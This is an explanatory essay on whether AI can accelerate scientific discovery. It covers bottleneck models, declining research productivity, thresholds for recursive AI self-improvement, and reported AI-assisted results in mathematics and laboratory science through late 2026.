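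Real scientists do better than this. Someone looking for one contaminated sample among 1,000 could test them one at a time, which would take about 500 tests on average. But if the test works on mixtures, they can pool half the samples, test the mixture, and then repeat with whichever half is contaminated. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With a million samples, testing one at a time would take about 500,000 tests, while pooling would take 20. Luuk replies that richer tests would bring only a constant gain that the ceiling already covers. In this example the gain grows with the number of samples, although a perfect chooser who somehow knew the answer would still need only one test to confirm it.

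Faster tests would lower the minimum time. A project that needs nine tests of 100 days each takes 900 days. If the researcher first spends 100 days validating a method that cuts each test to ten days, the project takes 190. Luuk is right that the new method needs validation at the old speed, but it needs this only once. Luuk also acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster, and that the simulation ignores this. It seems that intelligence can't remove the need for tests, and that nobody knows how far it could shorten them.

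### Thinking and physical work

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu make a similar argument about the whole economy. Kording's example in *Intelligence saturation* is a baseball player. A better brain would judge the ball's path more accurately, but the player's arm can move only so fast, so at some point more thinking stops helping.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into physical work P and intelligence I. Output is

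Y = (τP^θ + (1 − τ)I^θ)^(1/θ),

where τ is the weight on physical work and θ does the same job as in Jones's model (they write it as ρ). If θ is negative and P stays fixed, output approaches a ceiling of τ^(1/θ) × P as intelligence grows. Their baseline has τ = 0.20 and θ = −0.67. The second column below starts from P = 1 and I = 1 and increases only intelligence. The third lets physical capacity grow as well, with the square root of intelligence.

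| Intelligence | Output, physical capacity fixed | Output, physical capacity growing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 8.6 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 212 |
| Unlimited | 11.0 | No limit |

If physical capacity is fixed, the first tenfold increase in intelligence more than quadruples output, while the third raises it by about 20 per cent. After that, output can grow only as fast as physical capacity does. Kording and Marinescu note that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, whereas the total capital used by American businesses has grown by 3.4 per cent a year.

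The ceiling's exact level is mostly illustrative. Nobody has measured how easily intelligence can replace physical work, so Kording and Marinescu borrow θ from studies of machinery and labour in American factories. They chose τ to produce an interesting pattern in wages. Within the range they consider, a τ of 0.10 puts the ceiling at 31 and a τ of 0.35 puts it at 4.8. The ceiling is even more sensitive to θ, rising from 5 at −1 to nearly ten million at −0.1, the two ends of their range. The ceiling is finite for all of these values, but a ceiling of ten million would be too high to matter in practice.

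Their empirical case for saturation is mixed. They cite a plateau in ability among top earners in Sweden, but Finland and Norway don't show one. They also cite the Nobel laureates Terman missed, but the rarity of the prizes can explain this. The modest effect of computers on economic growth is better evidence. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, yet computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point a year to growth.

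### Would better AI build better robots?

A reader of Kording's article objects that a lack of intelligence, not hardware, may be the main limit on robots. If so, better AI would make physical work more productive too, and P would not stay fixed. The third column of the table shows that the ceiling disappears even if physical capacity grows only with the square root of intelligence.

Kording and Marinescu anticipate this objection and reply that robots improve slowly. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing. But a robot's usefulness depends on more than its price. A $20,000 arm that can weld one kind of joint would be worth far more if new software let it do any job in the workshop, even if its price never fell again. The objection therefore still holds, although mining the metal, building the factories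 and supplying the power would still take time.

Robots would also help research less evenly than they help manufacturing. A robotic laboratory could run thousands of experiments in parallel and take over technicians' work, which in Jones's terms means a smaller ρ. But it could not make mice age faster, and adding more robots would not save time when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

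### The case of software

Jones expects the largest gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. Software design needs no lab animals and hardly any equipment beyond computers, so bottlenecks that appear even there are worth taking seriously.

Computing power could limit the speed of research, because AI researchers have to run large experiments to find out whether their ideas work. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes this argument with the same kind of formula. With θ = −0.2, unlimited superintelligent researchers would make AI software progress about 30 times faster. That matches a formula with equal weight on researchers and computing power, since 0.5^(1/−0.2) is 32. With the same weights and Kording and Marinescu's −0.67, progress would be at most 2.8 times faster. Forethought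 quotes the research group Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of θ, so this argument is no clear reason to prefer either number.

Ordinary programming can have bottlenecks too, because writing code is only part of producing software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the code and test it.

Suppose, for example, that an AI tool makes coding three times as fast, and that coding is half of the work behind a new release. By Amdahl's law, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

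1 / (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 1.5,

and even instant coding would only double its speed. But most of the remaining work is thinking as well, and a more capable system could take it over in a way that no system can take over the growth of a mouse. The limit would then rise as AI improved.

To replace these invented numbers with real ones, researchers would have to measure how much of the work AI can do. Jones suggests using benchmarks such as PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system in that 2025 study completed 21 per cent of them. Repeating the test with newer systems would show how fast ρ is falling for this kind of work, though replication does not test the choice of what to study.

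## Could discovery stay fast as ideas get harder to find?

The speedups in Jones's model, including the largest, 225 times, are only initial effects. Jones expects smaller long-run gains for anything that normally grows by a steady percentage, such as income per person or the number of transistors on a chip, because each further percentage gain gets harder. AI could therefore bring a temporary burst of discovery or an acceleration that sustains itself, though the second would take much more.

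### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020). They calculated research productivity, the rate of progress in a field divided by the research effort behind it. They usually measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of university graduates, which is roughly the number of researchers the money would pay for.

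The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in American farming. Yields per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while spending on research into better seeds and crop protection mostly grew much faster.

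"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures medical progress partly by the number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year. From 1970, research effort rose ninefold. Research productivity fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then recovered to a fifth of its original level by 2014. The paper also compares falling death rates from cancer and heart disease with the number of publications on each disease, and again finds an overall decline in research productivity. For the whole American economy, it uses growth in output that extra labour and equipment can't explain. By that measure, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

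Here, ideas getting "harder to find" means that each researcher achieves a smaller percentage improvement than before. Intel's first processor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, so doubling the count meant adding 2,300 more, while doubling the count on a modern chip means adding billions. Researchers' productivity has fallen only by this percentage measure, since each now adds far more transistors than their predecessors did.

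Ideas may have become harder to sell instead of harder to find, according to an essay in Asterisk. If so, the economy-wide figure overstates the problem. The argument is weaker for transistor counts, which don't depend on sales.

### What a tenfold increase would eventually bring

Economists often describe such a decline with the equation

dZ/dt = S^λ · Z^(1−β),

where Z is the level of technology and S is research input. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The parameter β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by Z gives the growth rate, S^λ · Z^(−β). When β is zero, a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. When β is positive, growth slows as technology advances, unless research input rises.

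Take λ = 1 and β = 3, and start with Z = 1 and S = 0.02, so that technology grows by 2 per cent a year. If S stays constant, the solution is

Z³ = 1 + 3St.

If AI permanently raises S tenfold, growth jumps to 20 per cent a year, then falls back to 2 per cent over 15 years. After 50 years, Z reaches 3.14, compared with 1.59 without AI. The ratio of Z with AI to Z without it keeps rising towards a limit of 10^(1/3), or about 2.15.

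More generally, multiplying research input by k eventually makes the level of technology k^(λ/β) times what it would otherwise have been. With the same λ and β, even Jones's 225-fold acceleration would eventually raise the level of technology only about sixfold.

Growth can still stay fast if research input keeps rising. In this example, S must grow by 6 per cent a year to sustain 2 per cent growth, and by 60 per cent a year to sustain 20 per cent (as continuous rates). So a tenfold increase in the number of researchers speeds up growth only temporarily, unless their number also grows faster from then on.

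β varies greatly between fields. The figures below, from the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), allow for the possibility that the average graduate has become less talented as more people go to university. This makes each annual fall one percentage point smaller than in the main analysis. The last column applies the formula above with λ = 1.

| Field | Period | Annual fall in research productivity | β | Eventual gain from ten times the research |
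|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 4.1% | 2.5 | 2.5 times |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 5.8% | 0.2 | 100,000 times |
| US farming | 1970–2007 | 2.7% | 1.6 | 4.2 times |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 8.9% | 6.4 | 1.4 times |
| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 5.1% | 5.7 | 1.5 times |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 2.5% | not estimated | – |

Cotton is an exception. When Bloom and colleagues include crop protection in cotton research, productivity rises by 2.3 per cent a year.

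The figure for chips is very rough, since a β of 0.25 would reduce it to 10,000. It also assumes that β never changes. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, so making them denser must eventually become much harder than it was between 1971 and 2014.

### Why a newcomer has more to learn

In 2009 Benjamin Jones proposed one reason for the decline, which he called the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates knowledge, newcomers must learn more before they can add to it. They can study for longer, or they can specialise more narrowly and work in bigger teams to cover the same range of knowledge. Jones found all three trends among American inventors.

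AI might avoid much of this burden because a language model trains on the literature of every field. Jones thinks this breadth may be an essential advantage, and gives the example of GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that searches for new materials among possible combinations of elements. But GNoME works within one field, so it is weak evidence that a machine could combine knowledge from distant fields.

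The time spent studying is only a small part of the burden. A researcher who trains from age 20 to 30 and then works until 65 would gain ten working years by skipping the training, an increase of 29 per cent. That is tiny compared with a 41-fold fall in research productivity. If the burden explains much of the fall, the larger part must be narrow expertise. A chemist, for example, may never hear of the result in physics that would solve their problem.

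The burden also grows as knowledge does, which makes it part of β. A learner that escaped it would have more than a one-time advantage, because its research would slow less with each advance. If β dropped from 3 to 2, for example, ten times the research would eventually raise technology 3.2 times instead of 2.15. But some of β probably comes from researchers making the easiest discoveries first, and a learner that knew every field would still be left with the harder ones. Nobody has measured how much each effect contributes to β.

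### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Kording and Marinescu also cite Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) as evidence of decreasing returns in science. That study scored about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on a scale from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the earlier work it built on, which suggests that it made that work obsolete. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent.

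Holst and colleagues (2024) blame faulty records for the decline. If the database lists no references for a paper, the paper gets the top score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because the score drops below 1 only when later papers cite the paper's listed references. Such entries make up a larger share of the older records, although most of the original papers have references. As the records improved, the average score fell. Park and colleagues replied that they still find a substantial decline after removing these entries.

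The dispute matters less for forecasts about AI than the work on research productivity does. Disruption scores measure how scientists cite one another, and Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers had stayed roughly constant. The average score can fall without any drop in the number of breakthroughs if scientists publish many more ordinary papers, although each breakthrough would then take more papers to produce.

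### When research feeds on its own results

So far research input has come from outside the equation. Suppose instead that better technology also increases it, so that S = Z^q. The growth rate becomes

(dZ/dt)/Z = Z^(λq − β).

If λq is smaller than β, growth slows as technology advances. If they are equal, growth is steady. If λq is larger, each advance makes the next one come sooner, without more outside input.

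With λ = 1 and β = 3, each doubling of technology would have to multiply research input by more than eight (2³). Better corn doesn't come close to increasing the research input to crop science that much. With a β of 0.2, as for chips, each doubling would need to increase research input by only about 15 per cent.

AI research is unusual because the AI it produces might do the research. In the simplest case, AI systems do all of the research on a fixed number of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency then lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so q is 1 and the condition becomes λ/β > 1. This ratio is the return to research. If it is 0.8, doubling the research effort eventually makes the software 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as efficient, which is too little to sustain the feedback loop.

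Above the threshold, the equation soon gives impossible results. If the growth rate is proportional to the square root of Z and the first doubling takes a year, each later doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the one before, and Z becomes infinite after about 3.4 years. Real technology would hit some limit first.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. This number compares the strength of the feedback with how fast research gets harder. In the paper's simplest model, more productive research speeds up progress without affecting whether the process amplifies itself. The same is true of the equation above, where multiplying the right-hand side by ten changes the speed but not the exponent. Fast AI progress is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a self-sustaining loop. The model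 also implies that several companies could pass the threshold together by sharing improvements, even if none could do so alone.

### Is AI research past the threshold?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to answer this question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration can sustain itself only if the product exceeds 1.

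The first is the return to research. They estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so training a model to a given standard takes a third as much computing as it did the year before. Staff and computing for research also roughly triple each year, so the return is about ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

The second is how much a more capable AI model adds to research effort, which nobody has measured well. The third is how much capability rises when algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate that it rises by 6.5 points each time efficiency multiplies by 2.72 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). If x is the unknown second quantity, the condition is

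1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x must exceed about 0.15.

Each extra point on the index would therefore have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that comes to

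4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. In a separate survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling would mean only about 4 per cent a point. And making people faster at their own tasks raises total research effort by less, since research also needs computing power.

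The threshold is just as uncertain. Published estimates of algorithmic progress include 2.5 times a year for the initial training of large models and ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. If research inputs triple each year, those figures imply returns to research of 0.83 and 2.1. The threshold would then be 18 per cent a point in the first case and 7 per cent in the second. The gain Anthropic's engineers reported would be enough to meet the lower threshold. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by its own coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now more than tripling each year, and algorithms are not improving faster to match, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

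A note for METR (2026) by two of the paper's authors calls their calibration "very loose" and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, and each new model seems to affect research more than the last. In one Anthropic test, Claude models from 2025 made better research decisions than human researchers half the time. By April 2026, a newer model did so 64 per cent of the time.

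### Low branches and low ceilings

Even if AI begins to speed up its own improvement, the speedup may not last. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that reaches only the lower branches clears them quickly and then has little to do until somebody builds a taller one. Whether progress continues depends on how much the agent's improvements help to build a more capable agent.

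One test of this uses a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that people worked about 16 hours for each 1 per cent gain, mostly on ideas that failed. METR then let six AI models work on an already highly optimised version with budgets of up to $10,000. AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The test is hard because people had already found the easier improvements, but AI would have to keep finding improvements after that point to sustain a loop of self-improvement.

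Some improvements also have a fixed ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, so it can become at most twice as fast. Other improvements help only in large training runs. If most improvements are of this kind, better algorithms would stop helping once companies could no longer expand their computing power, however good the AI researchers were.

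Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that automation will expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. If total research effort also rose 100-fold and then stayed there, a return to research of 1 would eventually make algorithms 100 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, and a return of 0.83 would make them 46 times as efficient. Either gain would be enormous but not self-sustaining. Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help but, as with Good's machines, that would not guarantee acceleration.

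### Loops through the rest of the economy

Those who expect AI to speed up its own improvement often count on more than better software. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add a loop in which AI raises economic output, the extra output pays for more computers, and those computers run more AI. AI also helps design better chips. They calculate that growth would become explosive if AI took over 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector, including research. At 8 per cent, the economy's long-run growth rate would double.

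Chip design matters most in their model. Automating a chip design task does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods, because returns to chip research have diminished so slowly. This slow decline is also why chips have a β of only 0.2 in the table above.

The 13 per cent figure is based on the assumption that tasks which only people can do never hold back the rest. In Jones's terms, θ is zero instead of the −1 he usually assumes. Davidson and colleagues themselves think such bottlenecks are important, but that AI could overcome them by taking over new tasks quickly enough. The speed of automation is therefore as important as the share of tasks already automated. Passing the threshold also doesn't mean that growth explodes soon. Just above it, the process could take many decades. In one calculation without bottlenecks, however, fully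 automated software research and a little automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years.

These results don't contradict those of Cunningham and colleagues (the two papers share an author). Cunningham and colleagues leave economic loops out of their numerical estimate, partly because they expect large ones to be slower. Building a data centre, for example, takes longer than copying a program.

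A loop in AI research could also close without accelerating discovery elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. They think acceleration is more likely, at least at first, in fields such as software and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. Medicine would benefit from AI researchers growing in number and ability, but with a β of 3, their effective input would still have to rise eightfold for each doubling of what medicine can do. Computers could supply the thinking at that rate for a while, but clinical trials would have to keep up.

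## What have AI systems discovered so far?

Jones expects some of the largest gains from AI to come in mathematics, and Cunningham and colleagues expect some of the earliest there. Since September 2026, AI systems have helped solve hundreds of open mathematical problems, including some of the most famous. They have achieved much less in laboratory science. AI also failed a careful test in 2026 on research that only an expert can judge.

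The results also differ in how original they are. A system may solve a problem someone else posed, combine known methods in a new way, or pose a new question or propose a new theory, as Einstein did with gravity. These categories overlap, because a new combination of known methods can solve an existing problem.

### What a proof checker can settle

Most of the mathematical claims come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, so nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote the proof. But SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem, and to judge whether the result matters. Suppose a file claims to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its formal statement covers only even numbers below 100. Lean will accept the proof, even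 though those cases are easy to check by hand and the open problem remains unsolved.

Checking a proof with software such as Lean doesn't show whether the result is new either. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found solutions that other people had already published. A proof checker would not have caught this mistake, because the proofs were correct.

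### Sixty-eight Erdős problems

Successes are hard to interpret without a count of the failures. In August 2026 OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the work of its model GPT-6 Astra. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried and failed to solve other major problems, but OpenAI did not say how many.

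In September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark that counts every failure. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked 68 that he considered both difficult and significant, about a tenth of those still unsolved. Each AI model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and has to write its proof in Lean. Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none.

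Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and its total rose to five solved problems. Astra solved two of them in every attempt (six of six and four of four) and the other three in only some attempts. It failed all 172 attempts at the remaining 63 problems. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but with the failures included, the whole exercise cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

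Having to write proofs in Lean makes the benchmark harder than the mathematics alone. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI had published that month, written by an unreleased model. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. The 17 is not directly comparable with the earlier count of 5, because OpenAI's system did not have to keep to Epoch's budget.

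### A counterexample that is easy to check

A polynomial map turns a few numbers into a new list of the same length by adding and multiplying. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. This is true with one variable, because a polynomial with a constant, non-zero slope must have the form y = ax + b, and x = (y − b)/a undoes it.

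In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a map in three dimensions that disproves the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. One can check such a map by calculating its Jacobian determinant and then finding two different points that it sends to the same place, which shows that it has no inverse. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that others had verified the result by the next morning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it with Isabelle, a proof checker that is separate from Lean.

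The mathematician Akhil Mathew had prompted the question, and people gave it to Claude, which solved it without explaining its answer. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen have since found simple properties that account for which combinations of variables appear in the map. They can't yet explain the coefficients.

### Fluids, forces and prime numbers

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven "Millennium Prize" problems. Before September 2026, mathematicians had solved only one. OpenAI and Anthropic researchers have since claimed solutions to two more and to half of another.

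The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The proof settles two statements in the official description of the problem, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Those statements allow an outside force to act on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses a force designed to cause the breakdown, according to *אחרי סערת OpenAI* in the Israeli newspaper Globes. Many mathematicians care more about whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

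OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof of the same result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean code proves the result differently from the paper. OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, so the theorem is better supported than the paper's explanation of it.

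Credit for the solution is also in dispute. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, suspected OpenAI of using his information without permission, which OpenAI denied. If he were right, the system would have had a much better starting point than the published literature. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their own 79-page proof, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. Nobody outside their team has yet reported checking it, and it depends on a numerical certificate that they have not released.

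Another Millennium problem concerns Yang–Mills theory, the family of equations from 1954 on which the electroweak theory is built. The problem asks for proofs that the theory exists, meaning that it makes mathematical sense without approximations, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November, after checking that the Lean statement corresponded to the problem. They published about a million lines of code. There is also a 1,147-page version in ordinary language, but OpenAI had not released it, and the physicists did not claim to understand it fully.

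The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how far the number of primes differs from its expected value. Riemann thought that all of them, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many. On 20 November Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had produced with Claude.

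Volunteers checked the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the proof uses a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the argument. Two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false argument, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The communities say they have full confidence in the result. The Clay Institute will take longer because its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

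### Where the ideas came from

Verification has shown that the Riemann proof is correct, but not what is new in it, and Alpöge does not yet understand all of it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes Brian Conrad of Stanford, who called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that having a proof and understanding it are now two different things. Understanding the proof matters more than usual for the Riemann hypothesis because hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis, and mathematicians mainly hoped that a proof would give them ideas to use elsewhere.

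OpenAI's unreleased model had already proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October. This is a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis, that the zeros are at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the proof. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof uses many things people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

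The Yang–Mills proof also builds on earlier human work, in this case techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except that it was very complicated. He thinks ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the problem needed more expert work of a kind that people could already do. This is what one would expect from Bostrom's collective superintelligence, and it fits Price's picture of discoveries that are within reach but go unmade.

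The full Riemann proof may be different. Keating had only just seen it, but his first impression was that it takes a new approach. Alpöge chose the direction and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compares the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". In June the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), predicted a similar arrangement, in which people do the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work. But if Claude found steps that Alpöge can't yet follow, the technical work may contain new ideas too.

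Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day as Alpöge. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers it credible and sees no major gaps. If it holds up, the hypothesis will join Merton's list of multiple discoveries, with the same result reached at the same time with the AI system and without AI.

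### Results from the laboratory

No program can confirm a claim about living cells, so someone has to run an experiment. It is therefore especially important to ask which parts of the work the AI system did.

In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, 2026) reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the discovery was already well under way before Claude contributed, and how much Claude added depends on what the group had told it.

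In 2025, researchers at Imperial College London asked Google's "AI co-scientist" how certain virus-like pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. Its leading hypothesis was that they take tails from several kinds of virus, which the researchers had already found in the laboratory but not published. However, the system had read a 2023 paper by the same group showing that these pieces of DNA take viral tails. It still had to infer that the tails came from several kinds of virus, but this was a much smaller step than it first seemed. People chose the question and ran the experiments, and the AI independently proposed the hypothesis.

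Robin, a system that the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse described in 2025, came closer to doing a whole study. People chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which damages sight. Robin read the literature, suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste, and proposed drugs to test. Human scientists carried out the tests, and Robin analysed the results and suggested further drugs. One of these, ripasudil, worked in cultured cells, but that does not show that it helps patients. Doctors already used ripasudil to treat glaucoma, another eye disease, and the mechanism Robin connected it to was also known.

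### When only an expert can judge

The problems so far had a clear standard for success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on problems without one. The research questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that analyses tables can detect that new data differ from the old. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of computing, plus further computing for experiments, and had to write a paper. The original papers' authors then graded the results.

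Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. However, the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents failed even though their first ideas resembled the authors' own early approaches. They gave up on these ideas too soon, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then used its remaining time to argue that no approach of this kind could work. One grader called this a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the graders later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding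 caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's software. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It found more realistic data, but it also ran tests that were too small and produced nothing new. Neither the choice of model nor unspent money therefore fully explains the earlier failure.

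The agents were poor at three of Shockley's eight abilities: recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, and benefiting from criticism. If output depends on the product of all eight abilities, excellent engineering can't make up for these weaknesses.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering. But both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review. The agents had no option to report failure, so they may have written up negative results because they had to submit something. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The team plans to repeat the study with more questions and newer models.

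### Solving, combining and asking

The table sorts the main results by the kind of originality they show. The checks are those reported by late November 2026.

| Result | Source of the question | Check | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | Conjecture from 1939 | Several independent checks | Solved a posed problem |
| Astra's five Erdős problems | Erdős, selected by Bloom | Lean | Solved posed problems; methods not yet assessed |
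| Navier–Stokes, with a force | Clay Institute's list | Lean, but the paper doesn't match | Solved a posed problem; credit disputed |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Existing conjecture | Human experts | Solved a posed problem, largely by combining known ideas |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | Clay Institute's list | Lean and five physicists | Solved a posed problem by extending known methods |
| Riemann hypothesis | Clay Institute's list | Lean and several other checkers | Solved a posed problem, perhaps with new methods |
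| Bacterial gene transfer | Imperial College researchers | Their own earlier experiments | Combined known findings |
| Ripasudil for eye disease | FutureHouse researchers | Tests on cells | Combined known findings |
| Enzyme system | Already under study in Copenhagen, by the group's account | Credit disputed | Unclear |
| Two AI research papers | Authors of unpublished papers | Authors rejected both | Neither question answered |

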